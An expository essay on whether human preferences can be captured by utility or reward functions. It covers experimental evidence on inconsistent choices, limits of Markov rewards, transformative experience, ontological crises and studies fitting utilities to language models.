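Participants saw the chances of winning as slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when they compared neighbours but the better odds when they compared the $5 gamble with the $4 one, which would make their preferences cyclic. He held a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, picked eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had them choose between each pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed the pattern he expected.

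Later researchers doubted that this showed cyclic preferences. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne re-analysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight participants. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober ran a similar experiment with 18 people. Nearly all the results fitted a model in which each person's ranking is always transitive but changes from moment to moment.

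When a person's ranking changes, their most frequent choices can form a cycle that no single ranking contains. Suppose someone is in each of three moods equally often. In the first they rank tea above coffee above juice, in the second coffee above juice above tea, and in the third juice above tea above coffee. Over many days they choose tea over coffee two times in three, coffee over juice two times in three, and juice over tea two times in three. A Boltzmann learner would give all three drinks the same utility and predict an even split for every pair, even though the person has a clear favourite each day.

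Larger studies have tested consistency using budget choices much like Ann's and Ben's shopping. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each. In each decision, the participant divided points between two accounts at a given exchange rate, knowing that each account was equally likely to be the one that paid out. They then scored each person's consistency using Afriat's measure of wasted budget.

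Younger people and those with more income or education were more consistent. Households whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15–19% more wealth on average, after adjusting for income, education and occupation. This suggests that the scores reflect something about how people decide outside the experiment, though a correlation can't establish that inconsistency makes people poorer.

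A high consistency score doesn't guarantee that the fitted function describes what someone wants. Choi and colleagues point out that people may handle a hard problem by following a simple rule, which makes their choices consistent without revealing their underlying preferences. For example, someone who always puts the same number of points in both accounts gets a perfect score. A learner would infer that this person is extremely averse to risk, when they may only have wanted to finish quickly.

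Few people are perfectly consistent when the test is demanding. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed similar choices by 154 people who divided a budget among three possible events. Only 20 of them (13%) fitted an increasing utility function exactly, but at least 68% pass if the test tolerates wasting 10% of the budget. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most were approximate utility maximisers who were indifferent between at least one pair of different items. If they had been allowed to pick only one item at a time, switching between equally good items could have looked like inconsistency.

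### The Allais choices

Independence has a more famous counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. It uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The table shows what each ticket pays in two separate choices, one between Safe and Risky and one between Modest and Bold.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
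| Risky | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Modest | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Bold | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose Safe over Risky, because they don't want to give up a certain million. They also choose Bold over Modest, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. If nothing has a utility of 0, these choices imply:

Safe over Risky: u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m), so 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m)

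Bold over Modest: 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m)

No utility function satisfies both lines. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options in each choice, so by Independence they shouldn't affect the decision. Without them, the two choices are identical.

A learner that saw only the choice of Safe would infer that $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much as $1 million. It would then pick Modest for the person, who would have refused it. If it saw only the choice of Bold, it would make the opposite error.

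People can also violate Independence by pursuing a goal that seems sensible. Suppose an investor wants the highest average income that keeps her risk of losing her home at 5% or less. Plan A pays £30,000 with a 4% risk, and Plan B pays £60,000 with an 8% risk, so she prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether she follows her plan or takes a safe job that pays £20,000. Choosing A gives her an average of £25,000 and a risk of 2%, while choosing B gives her £40,000 and a risk of 4%. Both are now within her limit, so she prefers B, even though the safe job is the same whichever plan she chooses. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show that maximising one quantity subject to a limit on another can violate Independence and Continuity.

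When the odds are unknown, a learner can also be wrong about a person's beliefs. In the experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed, one event had a known probability of 1/3 and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown way. Some people bet more on the known event than on either of the others, even when one of those was cheaper to bet on. If such a person has a single set of probabilities, they must think the cheaper event has a probability below 1/3. If they do the same after the prices of the two unknown events are swapped, they must think the other event's probability is below 1/3 too. The two probabilities have to add up to 2/3, so no single set of probabilities can explain both choices.

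None of the 154 people fitted expected utility exactly, and only 29% did so with a tolerance of 10%. For 43% of people, a model that includes aversion to unknown odds did better than one with fixed probabilities, but for 45% it did worse. Dembo and colleagues therefore warn against using any single model for everyone.

### Descriptions and changes of taste

In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. The second group could let 400 people die for certain or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These are the same options in different words, but only 22% chose the certain one. A learner would infer from the first wording that people avoid risks with lives and from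 the second that they seek them, and no utility function over the number of survivors fits both results.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) interprets such effects as signs that people lack a clear preference between some options. It also describes how to keep Completeness by studying preferences in one narrow setting, such as direct choices, and leaving out other kinds of judgement. That can work for a psychologist who wants to describe choices, but anyone building a value learner would still need a reason to think one setting is a better guide to what people want than another.

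Changes of taste cause a similar problem. Suppose someone picks metal over jazz 90% of the time for five years, then only 10% of the time for the next five. A learner that pools equal numbers of choices from both periods will infer that they like the two equally, which was never true. Using only recent choices avoids this, but leaves less evidence and treats the newest taste as the right one. Choi and colleagues note that a change in some unobserved factor can also make someone fail a consistency test, even if their choices would have been consistent without the change.

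### Why added-up rewards can't keep a promise

Suppose Nadia may or may not promise on Monday to help a friend move house on Saturday. If she promises, she would rather help than stay at home. If she doesn't, she would rather stay at home. A learner that gives each day's event a reward and adds the rewards up needs:

After a promise: r(promise) + r(help) > r(promise) + r(home), so r(help) > r(home)

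Without one: r(no promise) + r(home) > r(no promise) + r(help), so r(home) > r(help)

The contradiction disappears if the description of Saturday records the promise, because "at home after promising to help" can then have its own reward. But the designer has to know in advance that promises matter, as do debts, apologies and whose turn it is to cook. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives promise-keeping as an example of a preference that reward functions can't easily express unless the designer adds such details. A learner with no record of Nadia's promises would observe her helping on some Saturdays and not on others. It might infer that she hardly minds either way, and book something else on the day she had promised to help.

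This is a limit of additive rewards, not of utility functions in general. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over whole histories need only satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to have a reward that depends on everything so far. The reward for each new event is simply the amount by which it raises the utility of the history. Computing it can require a complete memory, however. For a reward that depends only on the latest event, they show that a fifth axiom is both necessary and sufficient. It implies that if the same event t comes before two possible continuations A and B, then

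u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. An earlier event can therefore shrink a preference between two continuations but can't reverse it. If helping is 2 points worse than staying at home when considered alone, then after a promise it must be between 0 and 2 points worse. Nadia's preference violates the axiom because the promise makes helping better.

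Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express. This holds for each of the three ways they considered to specify a task: a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a ranking of ways of behaving, and a ranking of the sequences of events that result. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position.

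For example, suppose a robot passes through two rooms and should switch off the light in exactly one of them. If "off, then on" and "on, then off" both earn the highest possible total reward, then "off, then off" and "on, then on" must together earn twice that maximum, because the two pairs contain the same four actions. Neither can exceed the maximum, so both must equal it, and the robot would have no reason to avoid leaving both lights on.

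Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable behaviour in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward function. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. Even when each of several environments has a suitable reward function, there may be no single function that works in all of them, which matters for a learner that uses a reward function from one setting in another.

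Using several rewards removes some of these limits. In the lights example, one reward could count the lights the robot leaves on and another the lights it switches off, with at least one of each required. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of acceptable behaviours can be picked out by some collection of rewards, provided the behaviours aren't random. Bowling and colleagues point out that using several rewards means giving up at least one of the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a single reward can encode only goals without incomparable options.

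### The axioms as an ideal

A defender can accept all these results and reply that the axioms describe how people should choose. Bowling and colleagues respond similarly to the evidence on human irrationality, arguing that a goal is distinct from how people behave in pursuing it. In the classic example, Savage made the Allais choices himself, then set out the tickets as in the table above, decided that he had made a mistake and changed one of his answers.

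The usual argument for the ideal is the money pump. Someone with the cyclic preferences Tversky was looking for would pay a trader one cent for each of the four steps from the $4 gamble up to the $5 one, then another cent to get the $4 gamble back. They would be five cents poorer, and the trader could repeat the process.

The investor can be money-pumped too. Before the coin toss, she prefers B. If the toss means her plan goes ahead, she now faces an 8% risk and will pay to switch to A. She would have done better to choose A at the start and avoid the fee.

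Both victims lose only if they are short-sighted. Someone who foresees the whole sequence can refuse the first trade, and the investor can stick to B or choose A in advance. Real losses also seem modest. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum, whose work Dziewulski and colleagues cite, measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could extract from it. Ann, for example, would lose £2 of the £10 she spends to a trader who bought each basket on the day it cost £4 and sold it to her on the day it cost £5. Echenique and colleagues found many violations in records of households' food purchases, but the amounts a trader could extract were small.

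Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Suppose the emigrant has A+, the slightly more secure version of life A. She can't rank A+ against B, so she might agree to swap it for B. She can't rank B against A either, so she might then swap B for A and end up worse off than she started. She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. Having given up A+, she would refuse A and keep B.

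She can follow the rule without ranking A+ against B, so the threat of a money pump gives her no reason to complete her preferences. But the rule makes her choices depend on her past. She can't accept A, but someone who had B from the start could, so a function that scores only the lives themselves can't reproduce what the rule allows. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that neither rational agents nor AI systems need to have preferences that a utility function can represent.

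### Ranking courses of action

Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who wrote *What is ambitious value learning?*, offers a weaker defence in the discussion below the essay. He argues that even if contradictory behaviour shows that people have no true utility function, a learner could aim for a different one. In theory, someone could rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best and find a utility function that makes it optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does, and Shah thinks it is very reasonable to assume that the ranking exists.

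This defence assumes much less about people than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do. People's actual choices don't have to be consistent, and the ranking doesn't have to cover gambles. But the function may contain very little information. One that gives 1 to the best sequence and 0 to all the others meets the requirement, but it is useless if the best sequence is impossible. A system that can't achieve the best sequence needs the rest of the ranking, and one that is unsure what its actions will lead to also needs to know how much better one result is than another.

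Another commenter objected that "best" is a value judgement. The commenter argued that anyone who tried to produce the ranking would have to make many difficult decisions and would worry about getting them wrong, but couldn't describe the standard that would make them wrong. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively. He thought there is in principle a best way to make those decisions, though it may depend on people's own judgement. He added that a system that narrowly missed the target might do only slightly worse.

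The defence therefore shows that a target function can exist for people who violate the axioms, but does not identify that function. Someone who regards the Allais choices as a mistake and someone who regards them as reasonable caution could each produce a complete ranking with its own utility function, and Shah's argument would apply equally to both.

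## Do outcomes nobody has considered already have a value?

A complete ranking of the kind Shah has in mind would have to include outcomes nobody has thought about. De Font-Reaulx's definition of a valuation seems to cover them, since it concerns how a person would judge an outcome if they encountered it. But a person's judgment of an outcome may depend on how they encounter it.

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell give the example of a diner who tries a dish called escamoles for the first time and enjoys it. Then someone mentions that escamoles are ant larvae, and the diner is disgusted. Someone else adds that they are very healthy, and the diner's opinion of the same food improves again.

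The order in which people hear arguments may matter too. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* expected that their values would be different if they had read the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer, instead of the other way round. A person's state also affects their judgement. Sotala mentions that someone out alone at night may start to fear familiar routes that they normally find comfortable.

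*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that different contexts evoke different evaluations, which evolved at different times, and that therefore no single utility function over outcomes can replace them. A function could also take the context as an input, but a learner would then have to decide which context's evaluation to trust.

There are three main answers to whether an unconsidered outcome already has a value:

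- The person's other values and beliefs already fix it, so a learner only has to work it out.
- It is whatever the person would conclude after reflecting under certain conditions, such as having accurate information and plenty of time.
- It is partly open until the person decides, so a learner has nothing definite to predict beforehand.

The choice between these answers hardly matters for a scorpion in the bedroom, but it does for inventions that change what people can do.

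### Aeroplanes over private land

Sotala gives a historical example. American law traditionally held that landowners controlled everything above their land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". The aeroplane raised the question of whether landowners could forbid flights overhead. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Justice Douglas wrote that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits.

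A learner that had recorded only landowners' old preference for unlimited control of the air above their land would have concluded that they wanted to ban aeroplanes. Sotala suggests that it would reach a better answer by considering the reasons behind the preference. If landowners had wanted control of the air so that they could build and have some peace and quiet, a plane far overhead would hardly affect them. Limiting the right did them little harm and made new kinds of travel possible.

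The same reasons count against a plane that skims the chimney, but they don't fix the height at which a landowner's objection should end, so somebody had to choose a boundary. The old values therefore settled only part of the question. The law in this example also balanced landowners' interests against travellers', so it can't show exactly what any one landowner would have concluded.

### Which possible life should count?

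In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, Wei Dai objected to its idea of learning from simulated lives with false memories. Different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so observing them across many invented lives would not produce one consistent utility function.

Shah suggested keeping the person's real memories and varying only what happens from now on. He added that if different experiences do lead to different values, that is a good reason to think no method that has an AI maximise expected utility can work.

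Dai was more hopeful and proposed learning in two stages. The system would first learn what kind of life the person wants while they work out their values. They might want a safe place to think, discuss philosophical problems and get help from the AI, without anything else trying hard to influence them. The system would then predict a range of lives that fit these wishes and learn the full utility function only from those.

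Shah replied that this proposal assumes people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. But they might, for example, say they want freedom from manipulation when they would have been better off letting the AI argue with them about their values. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. He said he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI influence his values safely. Shah thought the method might still get close enough to lead to a great future.

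The proposal improves on picking a life arbitrarily, because it lets people say when they would trust their own judgement. But they may still reach different verdicts across the lives they prefer. Suppose someone would welcome a new technology in 70 of 100 such lives and reject it in the other 30. The 70% measures how common approval is, not how good the technology would be for this person, so the system still needs a rule for combining the verdicts.

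Shah expected this sort of disagreement, since people who hear different convincing arguments may reach different goals. The commenter who had started by reading Singer agreed, but hoped that the order of arguments would rarely make something very important to them completely unimportant.

### Experiences people can't imagine beforehand

Reflection is harder when a person can't imagine the outcome. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, L. A. Paul (2015) calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. Her model is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Mary learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing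 their core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child is transformative in both ways for most people.

Many people decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul argues that they can't know this beforehand, so they can't give the outcome even an approximate value. Standard decision theory needs such a value, so this way of deciding isn't rational, whichever option they choose.

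Paul thinks rules for choosing under ignorance don't help. Someone in an unfamiliar restaurant can play safe by ordering the steak, because they know roughly how good or bad a steak can be, but a person who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't say how bad it could be. Other people's descriptions don't convey the taste, and she thinks parents' descriptions of parenthood fail in the same way.

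The main reply is that a person can treat their own utility as one more thing they are uncertain about. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to apply to adopt a child. Suppose that 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If the applicant is sure to succeed and has no other evidence, the expected utility of applying is

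0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If not applying is worth 0, applying is slightly worse, so the applicant should decide against it. Parents can report how much they value having a child even if they can't convey what it is like. *Expecting the Unexpected* adds that people can partly know what a new experience is like from its resemblance to familiar ones.

According to Pettigrew, Paul accepts that people can form such probabilities but thinks that relying on statistics about others would alienate people from their own decisions. This concern matters more for a system that acts on a prediction of someone's judgement without asking them than for one that only makes the prediction.

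Pettigrew also points out that Paul argues only that the applicant can't know the utility of parenthood beforehand, not that the utility doesn't exist yet. The reply works only if the utility already exists, because otherwise the applicant has nothing to be uncertain about. The 30% would still describe other parents, but it wouldn't be the probability of any fact about the applicant.

In *Transformative Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang considers choices that change a person directly, rather than through an experience that follows. Suppose a student is torn between medicine and music, and starts to care more about medicine because she has committed to it. An AI system might predict her decision correctly, but that would not show that she already cared more about medicine. If the system enrolled her in medical school before she decided, she might never make the commitment.

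### When the outcome changes the judge

Even if a system knows exactly how someone's utilities will change, it has to choose which ones to use. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) argues that standard decision theory gives no guidance on this choice. In some cases the person's current utilities seem right, in others the future ones do, and in others both seem relevant.

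Suppose a woman without children rates her life at 6 and parenthood at 4. If she became a parent, she would rate parenthood at 9 and life without children at 2, on the same scale. De Font-Reaulx's definition suggests using the 9, because that is how she would judge parenthood once she encountered it. But the same reasoning would favour a drug that made her delighted with whatever she had. A system that maximised such valuations would have an incentive to change people's standards instead of meeting them.

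Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, propose a condition that excludes the drug. They interpret Paul's examples as cases where a person becomes aware of new possibilities. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness they had never imagined, or realise that their child's sociability affects how much they enjoy being together.

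Before this happens, the person can use a catch-all outcome for whatever they haven't thought of. Steele and Stefánsson suggest valuing it by asking how the person would judge it if they were aware of more but otherwise the same. If the woman thinks this better-informed self is equally likely to rate the unknown part of parenthood at 4 or −2, she should rate it at 1 now. The drug doesn't count, because it changes more than her awareness.

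It may be impossible to separate awareness from other changes here, since people often learn what parenthood is like and become attached to a child at the same time. The method also requires the woman to have some idea of what her future judgements might be. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that their principle may rarely apply.

### What stays the same after a discovery

Economists face a similar problem whenever a new product appears. In 1966 Kelvin Lancaster complained that consumer theory replaces the old utility function with a new one, so that even complete knowledge of someone's preferences among existing goods is no help. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) offer a partial solution for choices under uncertainty by specifying what stays the same after a discovery.

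In Karni and Vierø's *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), a state is a complete list of what each available act would lead to. Two acts with two possible consequences give four states. If a person discovers a third consequence that either act might have, there are nine. Karni and Vierø assume that the person ranks lotteries over the old consequences as before. They also derive a rule that the old states keep their relative probabilities. If two old states had probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the new states together get a probability of 20%, the old ones fall to 48% and 32%.

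A discovery can still reverse a person's choices. Suppose a traveller gives the ferry a 90% chance of arriving on time and the train an 80% chance. Arriving on time is worth 1 to her and arriving late is worth 0, so she chooses the ferry. She then learns about seasickness, which she had never considered. She gives it a 20% chance on the ferry and a value of −2, whether or not the ferry is late. If she isn't seasick, the ferry's chance of being on time is still 90%. Its expected utility is now

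0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.32

The train's is still 0.8, so she changes her mind, even though the ferry is as punctual as before and she still prefers arriving on time to arriving late.

*Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2018) shows that the model permits arbitrary reversals when new consequences appear, even if an observer can work out how the person ranks them. The model preserves old comparisons, but the traveller has to supply the −2 herself. A 2012 version of Karni and Vierø's paper drew on the idea that people's preferences about satisfying basic needs don't change. If that is right, a learner might derive the −2 from how much the traveller minds feeling ill.

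### Splitting one outcome into two

Sometimes a person has already valued an outcome but described it too coarsely. Suppose a farmer assigns −10 to someone crossing his farm just above the roof and 0 to someone crossing it high in the air. Before aeroplanes, he thinks 99% of crossings would be low, so by Jeffrey's rule "someone crosses the air above my farm" is worth −9.9. Once 95% of crossings are high, it is worth only −0.5. The value of −9.9 was a fair summary at the time, but applying it to an airliner would be a mistake.

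*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey's framework to people who refine their values by thinking about their options in more detail. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each considers sharing it no better than fighting over it. They realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Share the orange" then splits into two outcomes, one in which each gets the part they want and one in which each gets the other part. If these outcomes are worth 3 and −3 to each of them and seemed equally likely, sharing was worth 0 on average before they realised this, but now they can choose the outcome worth 3.

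London and Mohseni assume that a rational person's present value for an option equals the value they expect to give it after further thought. So the person shouldn't expect reflection to raise an option's average value, but it lets them choose the better version. London and Mohseni prove that refining one of the best available options is expected to benefit the person if they are uncertain about its versions and reflecting uses up nothing of value. If each refinement uses up the same amount of value and the expected gains keep shrinking, the person should stop once the next expected gain would be smaller than that amount.

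Refinement can remove a hard trade-off. For the emigrant choosing between freedom and security, "moving abroad" might split into several countries, one of which offers more security than home and just as much freedom. She could then choose that country without deciding how much each value matters. London and Mohseni show that this can happen, but not that it always will.

Their proof needs only probabilities for where the person's judgements might settle, so it works equally well whether reflection discovers the finer values or creates them. Their comparison of the person with an ideal agent who has already settled the value of every possible act does suggest discovery. The proof leaves out transformative changes, since refinement makes a person's existing commitments more precise.

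### Values stated in concepts that fail

A concept may also turn out not to fit the world, as happens to the diamond-making system when its new model of physics has no carbon atoms. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

De Blanc's method translates each state of the new model into states of the old one and then uses the old utilities. It searches for translations in both directions that make the two models match as closely as possible, both in the results of actions and in what the agent would observe.

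He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers it has five. The best translation matched the new ends with the old ends. It matched the new second and fourth locations with the old second and third, and divided the new middle location almost equally between those two. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and everywhere else got 0, as most people would expect.

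If the old second location had been worth 1 and the old third 0, the new middle location would have been worth about 0.5. The method would produce this number whether or not the agent's designers agreed with it. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes.

Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that all human values depend on people's models of the world in this way. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world lower if the pictures show mass graves, but misses a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI might conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news, when the person wants genocides not to happen. The AI should therefore serve what people care about in the world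 rather than their impressions of it.

Some people care about things that don't exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, rather than just wanting to believe they are, an AI can't do anything to satisfy the wish. It may make bad predictions if it uses the person's model of the world, but a better model may not include ghosts at all.

Wentworth thinks that some concepts still apply when a person's model of the world changes. Even an alien could recognise the pattern that "tree" refers to, for example, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. He also notes that people can value the happiness of strangers they will never think about. This supports the view that new instances of a familiar concept already have a value. It is less clear what someone who stops believing in ghosts should care about instead. They might care about the memory of the dead or about nothing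 in particular, and their old value doesn't determine which.

### Being wrong about one's own values

People often say things like "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it and it was pretty meh". Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks as evidence that people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs as they learn more. On their account, feelings of pleasure or disgust are evidence about a person's values, not the values themselves.

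This account would explain why the diner can discount the disgust at eating larvae. Suppose the diner starts out 50% sure that escamoles are good by their own standards. They think they have a 10% chance of feeling disgusted if the dish is good and a 60% chance if it isn't. Feeling disgusted lowers their confidence to 14%. They then realise that a reflex makes them feel disgusted by 90% of insect dishes, whatever their values. Taking the reflex into account, the chance of disgust is 91% if the dish is good and 96% if it isn't, so their confidence returns to 49%, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

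If people can be wrong about their values, there must be something for them to be wrong about, which suggests that at least some values are already fixed. But the way people talk is weak evidence that they make such mistakes. Someone who says "I thought I wanted that" may only mean that they expected to enjoy it more. A person who has just changed their mind might also describe the new value as one they had all along.

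### What observations could settle

To test whether the order of arguments has lasting effects, researchers could give several groups the same arguments about an unfamiliar technology in different orders, then record their judgements immediately and again after months of discussion. If the groups came to agree, the value people place on that technology would not depend much on the order. If the differences lasted, a value-learning system would have no good reason to treat one group's verdict as everyone's original value.

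They could also ask people to predict how they would value parenthood, then ask how they value it once they have children. Kauppinen's *What's So Great About Experience?* refers to studies suggesting that people significantly overestimate how much their choices affect how good or bad their lives feel. If this is true of parenthood, having children is less of a gamble with how life feels than many people think, although they may also value it for other reasons.

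Wentworth and Lorell's account makes a prediction that is easier to test. Telling people that a reflex caused their disgust should raise their opinion of an insect dish, but not of a dish they disliked for its taste.

No experiment could determine whether a woman's judgement of parenthood before having children should count for more than her judgement as a parent, or what to conclude if groups who heard the same arguments never agreed. Someone who thinks the value was already fixed could say that some of the groups were mistaken, while someone who thinks it was open could say that there was nothing to be mistaken about.

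In such cases, asking the person affected has a clear advantage over acting on a prediction. It lets the person decide if the value was still open, and may take only a little time if the value was already fixed. The system would still have to choose how to describe the outcome, which could affect the answer.

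## Do fitted utility functions predict new choices and actions? Tests on language models

A utility function that fits someone's past choices may fail to predict their next one. Testing this on people is slow. Nielsen and Rigotti asked their participants for 50 comparisons between gambles, and few people would answer thousands. A language model will answer as many as researchers can pay for. Each question can start a new conversation, so the model can't keep its answers consistent by remembering earlier ones. Researchers can fit a utility function to a large set of answers, then test whether it predicts the model's answers to new questions or its actions when it is given a task.

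If a function can fit thousands of answers and still fail to predict behaviour, then a good fit alone doesn't show what anyone values, including people. But the success rates in these tests apply only to language models, which learn from human writing and then from training that makes them helpful assistants. They have no body or income, and saying they would rather receive a kayak than a coffee mug has no consequences for them. People's answers in experiments are more closely linked to the rest of their lives. In the study by Choi and colleagues, for example, households that made more consistent budget choices also had more wealth.

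### A utility function for 500 outcomes

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote one-sentence descriptions of 500 outcomes. Some concern the model itself, such as "You receive a kayak", and others concern the world, such as a fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, in case a model tended to pick the option listed first.

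The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program selected which pairs to ask about. It started with a random selection and fitted a utility function to the answers. It then concentrated on pairs whose outcomes had nearly equal estimated utilities and had appeared in few questions so far.

The fitted function gives each outcome a normal distribution of utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

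P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike Boltzmann choice, this formula lets some outcomes attract more erratic answers than others. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 0.8 and a coffee mug a mean of 0.2. If both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 73% of the time. If both are 2, it should do so only 62% of the time.

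Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, chose more decisively and had fewer cycles in their choices. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1% of sets. The revised version of *Utility Engineering* (2025) adds that the function's accuracy in predicting a model's choices rises steadily with scale. The utilities of GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the study, also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typos or asked them after a long programming task.

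Mazeika and colleagues also tested the fitted utilities on lotteries. These utilities get their scale from choice frequencies, not from attitudes to risk, so they needn't predict choices between gambles. If $100 has a fitted utility of 0.6 and $0 has −0.4, a coin toss between them has an expected utility of 0.1, but a model's choices could easily imply a different utility for the toss. The gap between the expected and implied utilities shrank as models became more capable, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as with the outcome of an election.

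The larger models' utilities also had some of the instrumental structure that de Font-Reaulx describes. In one of 20 scenarios, Bob may or may not work hard for a promotion, and he ends up either promoted or burnt out and no longer at the company. If hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time, the utility of working hard should be close to 0.7 times the utility of promotion plus 0.3 times the utility of burning out. Larger models came closer to this pattern. It disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

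Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In all their other tests, the model chose between two labelled options. Even in this one, though, the model only stated a choice and didn't have to act on it.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". Someone who thinks a utility function only summarises choices would expect a compact summary of many choices, and so can accept all the results without accepting this conclusion. A mentalist would want evidence of something behind the choices, and Mazeika and colleagues offer some from inside the models. When a large model read a single outcome, a simple formula applied to its internal activity predicted its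 choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. In a small model, the formula did little better than chance. But Hayden and Niv's objection to the monkey experiments applies here too, because activity that tracks how pleasant a sentence sounds would also predict the choices, whether or not the model uses it to choose.

### From old outcomes to new ones

Fitting choices among a fixed set of outcomes is harder than critics sometimes suggest. Someone who answered all 45 comparisons among ten outcomes by tossing a coin would have about a one in ten million chance of producing a ranking without cycles. The low cycle rates are therefore evidence that the choices follow a consistent order. But the fitted function is only a list of means and variances for 500 outcomes, so it gives no value for any other outcome. The table shows four kinds of prediction that someone might want from it.

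| What the function has to predict | Example |
|---|---|
| A new comparison between familiar outcomes | A kayak or a horse, when the model has compared each with other things |
| A comparison that includes a new outcome | A better kayak or the same horse |
| The answer to another kind of question | The most that someone would pay for the kayak |
| An action | How hard someone works to win the kayak |

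Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested new outcomes without guessing their utilities. They reasoned that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They kept the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, which they count as 510, that had a feature that could become gradually better or worse. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, with the original in the middle. A ladder about receiving a generator, for instance, could run from a very poor generator to an excellent one.

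Checks removed about a third of the ladders, leaving 100. Ajayi and colleagues compared every rung with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, and the curve should never fall as the outcome improves. A curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 45%, 75% and 90% fails because it drops from 50% to 45%, a difference of one answer in 20.

Each model produced 3,000 curves. The table gives the share that never dipped for the models tested both with and without the chance to write out their reasoning before answering.

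| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
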